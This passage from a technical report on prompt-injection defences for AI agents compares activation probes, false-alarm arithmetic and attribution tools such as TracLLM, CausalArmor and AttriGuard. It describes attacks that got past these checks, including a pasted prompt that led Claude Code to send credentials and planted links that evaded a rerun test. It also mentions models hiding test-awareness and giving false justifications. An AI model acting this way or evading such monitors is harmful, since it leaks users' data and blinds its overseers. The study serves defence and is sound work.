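| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
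| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

In coding, the probes stopped about two thirds of the otherwise successful attempts on three of the four models, but few of those on Mythos 5. They protected Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 less in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface. They also did little there against an attacker who kept trying. Shade succeeded at least once against Opus 4.8 in 7 of the 14 computer-use scenarios without probes and in 8 with them. In coding, the number of such scenarios fell from 23 to 15 out of 40.

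Opus 5 without probes resisted more attack attempts than Opus 4.8 with them in both settings, so changing the model helped more than adding probes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's comparison leaves out false alarms, so it shows the benefit of the probes but not how much they disrupt legitimate work. Its browser tests also don't isolate the effect of the probes, because they add a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

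Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* includes probes among the defences that will never be fully effective, and describes an attack that a probe on tool results would not detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. The attack arrived as the user's own request, so no tool result was suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped it.

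### Access to the model's internals

A probe uses the model's activations, which are available only to whoever runs the model. A company that hosts an open model can record them and train a probe for its own agent. A company that uses a closed model through the provider's service normally receives only text, so it has to rely on whatever probes the provider runs. It usually can't retrain them on its own data, such as invoices, or change their thresholds. Even a company with full access will probably need to retrain its probe when it changes models, because the same activation can mean something different in another model.

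Dong and colleagues tested a partial solution for closed models. They gave Qwen3-8B the transcripts of other models' agent runs and applied a probe to Qwen's activations. The probe detected injections about as well as probes on the models that had produced the transcripts. A customer could use the same method to monitor an agent that runs on a closed model, since the customer's harness assembles the text that the agent reads. But the customer would have to pay for a second model to read everything, which removes much of the cost advantage. The probe would also measure how Qwen responds to the invoice, so it couldn't detect a change that occurs only inside the agent's model.

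## What activation monitors detect and how often they are wrong

The probes that Dong and colleagues trained on AgentDojo had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98, even in applications they were not trained on. A high AUROC shows that a probe can separate two sets of cases, but not which difference between them it uses. A probe can learn a feature that correlates with the label in its training data but has nothing to do with attacks, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. For the invoice agent, this would cause false alarms on genuine invoices that share the feature.

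### Passing the test without the model

Kale and Vishwanath looked for shortcuts in six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each. They began with Dong and colleagues' procedure, in which positive cases are points where the agent has just read an injection, and negative cases are other points in the same attacked runs, such as the moment before the agent opens the tampered file. Positive and negative cases therefore also differ in how far the task has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

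The researchers tested how much these differences matter by building a classifier that uses seven numbers and none of the model's activations. Four of the numbers describe the position in the conversation, such as how many tool outputs the agent has received, and three are text lengths. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, not far below the probes' scores. The position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

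Testing on new data doesn't expose this problem if the new data contain the same shortcut. In every AgentDojo application, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make a tool output longer. Dong and colleagues took the small gap between their probes' scores on training data and on new data as a sign that the probes relied little on shortcuts, but the gap would also be small if both sets contained the same shortcut.

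In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a similar problem in a web agent that works from screenshots. They placed banners with malicious instructions on the screenshots, and a probe distinguished these from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. Then they replaced the words with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, colour and position. The AUROC for distinguishing malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

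That test had only 20 screenshots of each kind, too few to rule out a moderate difference, so Li and colleagues don't claim that the probe ignores meaning. They argue that a high score is evidence that a probe distinguishes clean from attacked screenshots, but not that it detects malicious content. For injections in text, four numbers about the conversation scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score reflects a flaw in the test rather than a good way to detect attacks, because one of the four numbers was the change in length from the clean version of the same input, which a monitor in real use would never have.

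### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath designed harder comparisons. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attack is in that file. The researchers kept the task and the moment fixed and changed only what the file contained:

- The *clean twin* is the same moment in a run without an attack, so the file contains an ordinary bill.
- The *harmless look-alike* has the attack's conspicuous formatting, but the message inside is harmless, such as a notice that a meeting has moved to Friday.
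- The *harmless instruction* is addressed to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The *plain-text attack* contains the attacker's request without the formatting.

A probe that flags the clean twin must be responding to the moment in the conversation, because the file contains nothing suspicious. A probe that flags the look-alike but not the twin is probably responding to the formatting.

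The researchers then trained new probes on clean twins and look-alikes labelled as harmless (*matched negatives*). They also added the other moments from clean runs and plain-text attacks labelled as attacks. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across the six models at a threshold of 0.5.

| Test case | Known applications: standard training | Known applications: matched training | New applications: standard training | New applications: matched training |
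|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attack that the agent obeyed | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |

The standard probes had learned something about injections, since they usually scored an attack above its clean twin (an AUROC of 0.87 in known applications). But most clean twins also scored above the threshold. Matched training raised this AUROC to 0.98.

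Each addition to the training data mainly removed one shortcut. In a separate comparison in known applications, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%. However, the look-alikes in training all had the same kind of formatting, and the retrained probes still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats.

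Detection in new applications depended heavily on the model. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean twins, the retrained probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B and 82% on Gemma-4-31B, but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. On two Nemotron models, it caught slightly fewer attacks than the standard probe. A company that adds an agent for a new kind of work would therefore have to retest the probe on that work. Even the good results in known applications may be somewhat inflated, because AgentDojo reuses attacker accounts and the probe may have learned to recognise them.

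Filters that read only text also flag harmless text. When *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of such filters, added an instruction-like opening to harmless text, one filter flagged about 92% of it.

### Reading an injection and obeying it

The probes above measure *exposure*, meaning that the agent has read an injection. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes this from *commitment*, meaning that the agent is about to follow the injected instructions.

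Sinha tested Qwen2.5-7B on 280 cases from AgentDojo's workspace application. Forty had no injection. In 99, the agent read an injection and ignored it, and in 141 it chose a tool the attacker wanted it to use, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. Each case had three steps, and the agent chose the tool in the third, so the probes predicting this choice used activations from only the first two.

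The first probe was trained to distinguish the 141 obeyed attacks from all other cases, but it mostly learned to detect whether the agent had been exposed to an injection. It separated ignored attacks from clean cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for separating obeyed attacks from ignored ones was only 0.672. It raised an early alarm in all 141 cases where the agent obeyed the injection, all 99 where the agent ignored it, and 18 of the 40 clean cases.

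Sinha then trained probes only on cases with an injection, so that exposure no longer helped. The same type of probe scored 0.763 for commitment, and a better one scored 0.853. Similar probes scored 0.896 on a Mistral model and 0.912 on an OLMo model. But a classifier that read only the visible text scored 0.855 on Qwen, so the activations gave no clear advantage. Asking Qwen to predict whether it would comply scored only 0.615.

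The probes of Dong and colleagues detect only whether the agent has been exposed to an injection, so they can score high even when the agent obeys it. The researchers had a language model rewrite injections until they succeeded against the agent. Without retraining, the probes detected exposure to these attacks with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B.

A security team that screens tool outputs needs to detect exposure even to attacks that the agent ignores, because the same sender may try again with a better one. But an exposure alarm shouldn't stop the task without a second check, or anyone could halt the invoice agent by emailing it obvious injections.

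The agent's commitment to obeying an attack would be a better reason to stop it, but the probes aren't accurate enough to be the only basis for stopping it. At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks the agent obeyed, Sinha's best probe also flagged 34% of the attacks the agent ignored.

Exposure probes may also miss fewer dangerous attacks than their overall detection rates suggest. For four of Kale and Vishwanath's six models, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the retrained probe missed in new applications. With Nemotron-Nano-9B, for example, the agent obeyed 1% of the attacks the probe missed and 25% of those it caught.

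### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs and 0.1% of them contain an attack. The probe detects 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. The probe is wrong about few harmless outputs, but there are 999 times as many of them as attacks. In general, if *q* is the share of outputs with an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

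*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Catching every attack would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, since 1,000 of 10,990 is still about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise that share to 49%. How rare attacks are matters just as much. If only 0.01% of outputs contained one, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A language model that took one second per alarm could check all 10,940 in about three hours, while a person who took a minute per alarm would need 182 hours.

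Kale and Vishwanath estimate costs by assuming that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, which they say is close to one estimate for CVs but higher than estimates for web pages. In known applications at the 0.5 threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check. At most 10,000 of these could be attacks, so at least 96.8% of the alarms would be false. With matched training, the number of second checks would fall to 74,000.

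### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold reduces these problems, but the developer has to choose it without knowing what future attacks will look like. One method is to collect normal tool outputs and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. This requires no examples of attacks. The table shows Kale and Vishwanath's results in new applications, again assuming that 1% of outputs contain an attack.

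| Threshold | Standard probe: checks per million | Standard probe: successful attacks caught | Retrained probe: checks per million | Retrained probe: successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| Flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
| Flags 1% of normal outputs in the new application | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

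When the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more of the successful attacks than the retrained one, with nearly the same number of checks. This threshold excludes most clean twins, which hides much of the shortcut's effect. Matched training is therefore most useful when the company can't set the threshold on its own traffic, or when that traffic contains many harmless instructions. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the checks in the last row would rise to 54,000 for the standard probe and 33,000 for the retrained one.

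The sample of normal outputs also has to be large enough. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the minimum size, using the same arithmetic as for a clean run of security tests in section 2. A developer who sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 5%, and 299 for a rate of 1%. The cases must be independent, so hundreds of near-identical invoices from one supplier would count for much less.

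Gao tested this method on AgentDojo with probes that predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would carry out the attacker's task. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 10%. On new user tasks, the rate was 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for a combination of the probe with text-based predictors. If both sets of cases came from the same distribution, a rate as high as the probe's would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks evidently differed from the old ones.

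Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack when the threshold allowed it to flag at most 5% of harmless cases. This can happen when a few harmless cases score higher than the attacks. Suppose six of 100 harmless cases score 0.99, the other 94 score below 0.5, and every attack scores 0.9. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags the attacks also flags the six harmless cases, so a threshold that meets the 5% limit catches no attacks.

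Gao's tests show that a developer can't choose between probes by AUROC alone. The tests covered one small model and included fewer cases with a successful attack than the minimum of 40 Gao had planned, so they are too limited to show that activation monitors generally fail.

### Several readings in one task

A probe may score an agent many times during one task, usually after each tool output. If the readings are independent, the risk of a false alarm grows in the same way as an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts (section 1). With a false-alarm rate of 5% per reading, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for 5 readings, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. If an agent reads 20 emails in a normal task, the probe would raise a false alarm in most tasks.

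Readings of the same conversation are rarely independent. With 20 readings per task and a false alarm rate of 5% per reading, the share of tasks with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the same harmless feature causes every false alarm, to 100%, if no two occur in the same task. A company can't work out from the rate per reading how often the monitor will interrupt work, and Gao recommends measuring false alarms per task. If the 20 readings were independent, the developer would need a rate of about 0.26% per reading to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, and the stricter threshold would miss more attacks.

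In the AgentDojo test, Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered one, so each harmless retry added another chance of a false alarm. This suits a system that may retry a task many times, but a company whose agent tries each task once would have to set and test its threshold separately.

### When an alarm comes too late

A probe that scores the agent just before each response runs early enough to stop a payment if the harness waits for the score and any second check. Otherwise, the payment may go through before the alarm arrives, and the alarm is then useful only for investigation.

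Sinha measures *lead time*, the number of steps between the first alarm and the harmful action. The first probe gave early warning of every attack the agent obeyed, but it also flagged every attack the agent ignored, so its warnings were of little use. The better retrained probe predicted commitment about equally well two steps ahead (0.878) and one step ahead (0.871).

Once the agent has proposed a tool call, a simple rule can compare the tool's name with a list of forbidden ones. This rule necessarily caught every harmful call in Sinha's experiment, because Sinha had defined harmful calls by the same names. The tampered invoice is harder to catch because the attacker wants the agent to use the payment tool that the user's task already requires, but with a different account number. Sinha's commitment labels don't cover this kind of attack, so it's unclear whether the probes would predict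 it.

### New attacks, languages and models

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests from users. The probes were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but simple word counts did nearly as well. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests they had not trained on, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the requests, depending on the model and the training data.

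The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded them, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of harmful requests. They had also learned to react to alarming words, with a false-alarm rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

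Some of that failure on new data may come from thresholds that no longer fit, or from training on only one collection of harmful requests. David and Fomin trained a probe on several other datasets and tested it on HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Wang and colleagues used. Its AUROC was about 0.81, and the classification instruction described in section 7 raised it to about 0.91. AUROC isn't directly comparable with the measure Wang and colleagues used, but the results suggest that a probe can keep much of its ability to rank requests even when its fixed threshold fails.

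Injection probes have done better on new data. Dong and colleagues applied probes trained on AgentDojo to a mixture of two other agent benchmarks and got an AUROC of 0.965. Probes trained on a Chinese translation of AgentDojo scored 0.953 on the English original, but the translation kept the benchmark's structure, so a shortcut based on position or length would also carry over. Nobody has yet repeated the language test with clean twins.

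Commitment probes are less reliable on new data. The score of Sinha's best probe fell from 0.853 to 0.572 on four new attack formats and to 0.684 in the travel application. A simpler probe did better, scoring 0.756 and 0.837, but these tests contained only 33 and 15 attacks that the agent obeyed. Attackers who know about a probe can also optimise their inputs to evade it, but neither Sinha nor Kale and Vishwanath tested this.

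*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors can also reduce detection by probes that read the activations at a single token. A stress test combining common errors lowered detection by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate, and adjusting the threshold did not fully restore it. Adding text after the user's message reduced the effect, because the probe then read activations further from the errors.

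A company may also update the model and keep the old probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that such updates can change the false-alarm rate at the existing threshold while AUROC barely changes. A company that checks only AUROC would therefore miss most of the damaging updates. Remeasuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them. A general test for changes in the data did too, but it also flagged about half of the harmless updates.

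## Explanations that an analyst can read

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, so someone has to review each alert and decide whether to stop the agent. A probe's score of 0.82 is little basis for that decision. A better alert would show what the agent is about to do, which text led to it and where that text came from. For the tampered invoice, the alert might show that the agent is about to pay an account missing from the supplier records, that the account number comes from the last sentence of this morning's email, and that the agent pays the supplier if that sentence is removed. An analyst could check all of this in a few minutes.

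An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader. Suppose an alert points to a line in capital letters at the top of an invoice, but the agent's choice depended on a footnote. The analyst finds the alert convincing, deletes the line and lets the agent continue, and the agent pays the attacker. Plausibility can only be tested on readers, but a developer can partly test faithfulness without them by removing the text that the explanation cites and checking whether the agent's action changes.

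### Shapley values

*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input a share of the responsibility for an output. One way to calculate the shares is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, apply it to passages of text. The share of part *i* is

φ_i = Σ_R [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ].

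- *n* is the number of parts.
- *R* is a group of parts that doesn't include *i*, and |*R*| is its size. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
- *v*(*R*) is the probability of the action when the model receives only the parts in *R*.
- The second bracket is the increase in that probability when part *i* joins the group.
- The first bracket is a weight. If the parts join one at a time in a random order, it is the chance that exactly the parts in *R* come before *i*.

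Suppose the input has two parts, the user's request and the tampered invoice, and the action is the wrong payment (invented figures).

| What the model receives | Chance of the wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| The request alone | 0.02 |
| The invoice alone | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.60 |

With two parts, both weights are ½. The shares are

request: ½ × (0.02 − 0) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.26,

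invoice: ½ × (0.10 − 0) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.34.

Together they make up the full 0.60.

The exact calculation needs a result for every combination of parts. Two parts have 4 combinations, but 20 parts have over a million. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore estimates Shapley values, for example by adding the parts in a limited number of random orders. LIME removes random groups of parts and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with one weight for each part. The simpler *leave-one-out* method removes one part at a time and measures how far the probability falls. In the example, it gives the request 0.50 and the invoice 0.58. These scores add up to more than 0.60 because most of the effect requires both parts, and each gets full credit for it.

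### Influence and legitimacy

These shares measure influence, which can be legitimate. Suppose the invoice is genuine and the agent pays it correctly. The chance of that payment is 0 with neither the request nor the invoice, 0 with the request alone (because the agent doesn't know the account number), 0.10 with the invoice alone and 0.90 with both. The request then receives a share of 0.40 and the invoice 0.50. The invoice also had the larger share in the previous example, where the payment was a theft.

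The formula doesn't include what the user wanted or who wrote the invoice, so it can't show whether the invoice should have had that influence. An analyst can use attribution to find the sentence to check, but still has to compare the account number with the supplier records.

### Attribution in long documents

Wang and colleagues tested how well several methods trace a wrong answer to the text that caused it. They inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents of about 11,000 words and divided each document into 100-word passages. Each method then had to select the five passages most responsible for Llama 3.1 8B's answer. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained injected text, and recall is the share of passages with injected text that the method selected.

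| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |
| Testing each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| LIME | 72% | 60% | 411 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 95% | 78% | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others with the same effect. Testing each passage alone did well because a single copy is enough to produce the wrong answer. But that method fails when two passages have to work together. In another test, where one passage defined a phrase and the other instructed the model to output it, it found only 14% of the malicious passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM. An attacker can use either arrangement, so relying on either method is risky.

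TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages. It discards the groups with the least influence, splits the rest in half and repeats until it reaches single passages. It also averages only the largest fifth of a passage's measured effects, since a passage may matter only in combination with certain others.

TracLLM takes nearly seven minutes per answer on a server with four high-end processors, which makes it better suited to investigating a theft than to preventing one. The tests also used questions about documents, so they don't show how well the method would trace an agent's tool call.

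### Testing a tool call before it runs

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, make attribution fast enough to use while an agent works. Their system checks only consequential actions, such as sending a message or writing a file, and treats each tool result as one part. It measures the influence of part *X* on action *Y* as

Δ_X = log P(Y | whole input) − log P(Y | input without X),

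divided by the length of *Y* in tokens. By default, the system flags any tool result with more influence than the user's request. In the invoice example, before dividing by length, the invoice scores log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4, and the request scores log(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8. The system would therefore flag the invoice.

It would probably flag the genuine invoice too, because the agent can't know the account number without it. The task continues after a flag. Another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions while keeping the facts, and the agent then chooses its action again. A false flag therefore adds some delay, and may remove some content if the rewriting goes wrong.

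Many commercial services don't supply the probabilities that the formula needs, so the researchers had a smaller open model calculate them. On DoomArena, a benchmark where an attacker reads the conversation and plants instructions in a shop's product catalogue, the system cut attack success against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and tasks took 1.38 times as long. Kim and colleagues warn that because leave-one-out removes only one text at a time, an attacker could spread the influence over several texts so that none stands out. An attacker who knows which smaller model the system uses could also prepare attacks using a copy of it. *AgentSentry (2026)* uses a related method that compares results over several steps and then lets the task continue with repaired input.

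*AttriGuard* describes a test that doesn't need probabilities. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system runs the agent again with the same history, but with tool outputs that another model has rewritten to weaken anything that works as a command. The original call goes ahead only if the second run produces a similar one. Suppose an invoice contains the supplier's real account number and an added instruction to pay a different account, and the agent proposes paying the different account. The second run should propose paying the supplier's real account, so the system blocks the original call.

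No static attack succeeded on AgentDojo. The researchers then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence and 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini 2.5 and 6 with Llama 3.3 70B. Meta-SecAlign, tested on the same Llama model, failed to stop the attack in 15. The checks roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama. They can also block legitimate calls when the two runs differ by chance. On Llama, the share of travel tasks completed fell by roughly 20%, which the researchers link to some of these tasks needing up to 18 calls.

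In all the successful attacks, the agent visited a website the attacker had chosen. The planted text only mentioned that more information was available there. It contained no command to weaken, and visiting the site looked like a reasonable way to help the user.

The method also can't verify content that the user has told the agent to rely on. A forged invoice with a false account number would produce the same payment in both runs. The system may be right that the payment follows from the user's request, even though the supplier doesn't get the money. The researchers excluded 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests because they were of this kind or needed no tool call.

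### Locating text that looks like an injection

*PromptLocate* (2025) describes a way to mark injected text without measuring its influence, for use after another detector has flagged an input. The system splits the text where neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning, then uses a trained detector to find the shortest opening stretch that contains an injection. It sets aside the last piece of that stretch as suspect and repeats the search until the remaining text appears clean. It also looks for data that accompanies an injected instruction by testing whether a piece of text makes the words after it less likely.

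The table shows how well it located injections in AgentDojo's standard attack when the agent used GPT-4o. Precision and recall are measured here over words instead of passages.

| Application | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98% | 96% | 65% | 0% |
| Travel | 86% | 94% | 54% | 6% |
| Slack | 97% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
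| Workspace | 86% | 90% | 23% | 6% |

Locating an injection took about 11 seconds on a modest graphics card and 6 on a faster one. On a second benchmark, the text PromptLocate marked had an overlap score with the real injection of at least 0.94 out of 1 for all seven attacks. Three attribution methods, including Shapley values, scored between 0.21 and 0.78. However, PromptLocate's detector was trained on labelled injections, so these scores don't mean that attribution is worse at finding the cause of an action.

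The system can also help an investigator identify which documents an attacker wrote. In one test, the researchers split an injection across three product reviews and mixed them with seven genuine ones. Checking each review separately wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine reviews and missed 32% of the malicious ones. The group search reduced these rates to 1% and 2%.

However, the marked sentence may not have influenced the agent. An analyst can check by removing it and running the step again, which combines PromptLocate's speed with a direct test of influence.

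### Sparse autoencoders

Attribution connects an action to the input, but doesn't show what the model computed in between. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to break a model's activations into *features* that a person can name. It converts a list of activations *h* into a much longer list of features *z*, then uses *z* to compute an approximation *ĥ* of the original. In a common version, training minimises

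‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises active features, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns to represent each token with a few of its thousands of features. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, one widely used set of autoencoders turns 3,584 activations into about 16,000 features.

To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. If these are all special offers, the feature gets a label such as "offers". Another language model writes many of these labels. Spanioli and David (2026) caution in *GATEWATCH* that the labels can be vague or wrong, and some features have no clear meaning. An alert built on such labels can therefore sound plausible without accurately describing what the model is doing.

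### Readable rules and accuracy in GateWatch

Spanioli and David's system, GateWatch, turns these features into short logical rules. In their example, a rule flags a message as spam if any token activates a feature for offers and the last token doesn't activate a feature for addressing someone personally. "Get your free prize" meets both conditions, but "Thanks, John" meets neither. Each rule can contain at most five or ten logical operations, such as "and" and "or".

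The researchers tested the system on 24 text classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B.

| Classifier | Features used | Readable rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on activations | None | No | 83.8% |
| Classifier over all autoencoder features in one layer | 16,384 | No | 81.7% |
| GateWatch, up to five operations | 3.8 on average | Yes | 80.5% |
| GateWatch, same layer and token as the other classifiers | A few | Yes | 74.0% |

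GateWatch's readable rule scored about three percentage points below the best probe. But GateWatch normally uses all 42 layers and every token, while the other classifiers use one layer and only the last token. When GateWatch was also limited to one layer and the last token, it scored 7.6 points below the classifier that uses all features.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the same few features did no better than the rules, so most of the loss probably comes from using so few features, not from the rules' logical form.

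GateWatch beat the classifier that used all features by 2.6 points on average on tasks such as spam detection, where the answer depended on which concepts appeared in the text. It was 5.6 points behind on tasks where the answer depended on how two pieces of text relate. This suggests it may struggle to detect injections, because an instruction to pay an account may be harmful or legitimate depending on the user's request. Spanioli and David did not test GateWatch on working agents.

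Readable rules may be more useful to the developer who checks a monitor before release. The probes in section 8 appeared to detect attacks but were partly responding to the formatting of an attack template. If a rule included a feature labelled "text in tags", a developer could notice that shortcut without running thousands of extra tests. Running 1,000 rules also slowed a server by only 2% to 3%.

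### Describing activations in words

A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the list of features with text. One model describes a set of activations in text, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. According to Sinha, such descriptions have revealed cases where a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output. The method's creators warn that the descriptions can also contain false claims.

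Sinha used a released version of this method in the AgentDojo experiment described in section 8. A classifier that read the descriptions predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would obey an injection barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.570. A probe on the same activations scored 0.853, so the descriptions had lost most of the relevant information. Generating three descriptions of each set of activations instead of one raised the classifier's score to 0.704.

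The descriptions would also have misled an analyst. In one case, the user asked for the time of a yoga class, and planted text in the calendar made the agent propose an email for the attacker. The description of the agent's activations was mostly about the format of a log file. Descriptions of this case and a similar one mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appeared in neither the user's task nor the planted text. A keyword system that sorted the descriptions into risk categories labelled both attacks as ordinary work.

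False details can survive training because a reconstruction may depend on a description's general style rather than on each claim. Sinha tested one small model, one layer and short descriptions, so larger versions may do better. Until someone shows that they do, an analyst should treat a description as a lead to check against the agent's input.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an analyst an explanation in plain language. If the invoice agent writes that the email contains new payment instructions and that it will follow them, that is a good reason for the harness to hold the payment. But the model generates this text the same way as the rest of its output, and it may not mention everything that influenced the action.

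An attacker can also influence the reasoning. *AttriGuard* rejects self-explanation as a defence because a compromised model can produce a false justification for a harmful call, such as that the supplier has changed banks. Wang and colleagues measured a similar problem by having GPT-4o cite the passages behind its answers. The citations identified 60% of the malicious passages, but only 36% when the attacker added an instruction not to cite them.

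Written reasoning can still affect what an agent does. When CausalArmor finds an injection, it removes the planted instructions and the reasoning that follows them. When that reasoning was left in, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, because it could lead the agent to propose the harmful action again. In at least some cases, then, a monitor that reads the reasoning can learn something about the agent's next step, though this result doesn't show that the reasoning was complete.

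When asked directly in Sinha's main test, Qwen recognised almost perfectly whether its input contained an injection (AUROC 0.985), but it was poor at predicting whether it would obey the injection (section 8). On attack formats from outside the main test, its predictions scored 0.442, slightly worse than guessing.

A model's written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for dismissing one, because an openly stated plan to follow a stranger's instruction is strong evidence of an attack, while an innocent-looking plan is only weak evidence of safety. Analysts have no reasoning to check when the model acts without writing any or the provider hides it from the customer.

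### Whether explanations improve decisions

Precision and recall measure whether a method found the right text, but not whether seeing that text helps an analyst make a better decision. Spanioli and David acknowledge that they haven't tested whether practitioners understand their rules, or use them more reliably than a list of a probe's largest weights. Kim and colleagues present explainability as a benefit of CausalArmor, but their main measures are attack success, task completion and delay.

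The main danger is *overreliance*, where people accept an explanation because it sounds right. Suppose explanations cut the time per alarm in section 8's example from a minute to 20 seconds, saving about 121 hours. If misleading explanations also caused the analyst to dismiss 5% of the 950 attacks the probe caught, about 48 attacks would get through, nearly as many as the 50 the probe missed. These figures are invented, but they show why a study needs to measure errors as well as speed.

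A fair experiment would give analysts the same mixture of real and false alarms, with only a score for some and an explanation for others. Some explanations should be deliberately wrong, because analysts' average performance with mostly correct ones could hide overreliance. The experiment should also last long enough for people to get tired. In Anthropic's test of approval requests (section 3), people refused a dangerous command less often as the session went on, and explanations may lose their effect in the same way.

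## How the defences perform together

A company can give its invoice agent a model trained to resist prompt injection, a monitor that reads each tool result and a policy that limits payments. A planted instruction then causes a theft only if it gets past all three. The combination adds less protection if attacks that beat one layer also tend to beat the others.

### Multiplying the failure rates

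Suppose the trained model obeys 4% of injections, the monitor misses 10% of those, and the policy fails to block 10% of the rest. The share of attacks that succeed is

0.04 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

An attacker who needed 17 independent attempts for a better than even chance against the trained model alone now needs 1,733.

The calculation is only as good as the middle figure. Written out in full, the chance of success is

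P(model obeys) × P(monitor misses, given that the model obeys) × P(policy allows, given both).

Researchers usually measure a monitor's miss rate on all the attacks in a test set, including those the model would have ignored. That rate can be used as the second factor only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that attacks that fool the model are no harder for the monitor to catch than others.

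### When one attack defeats two layers

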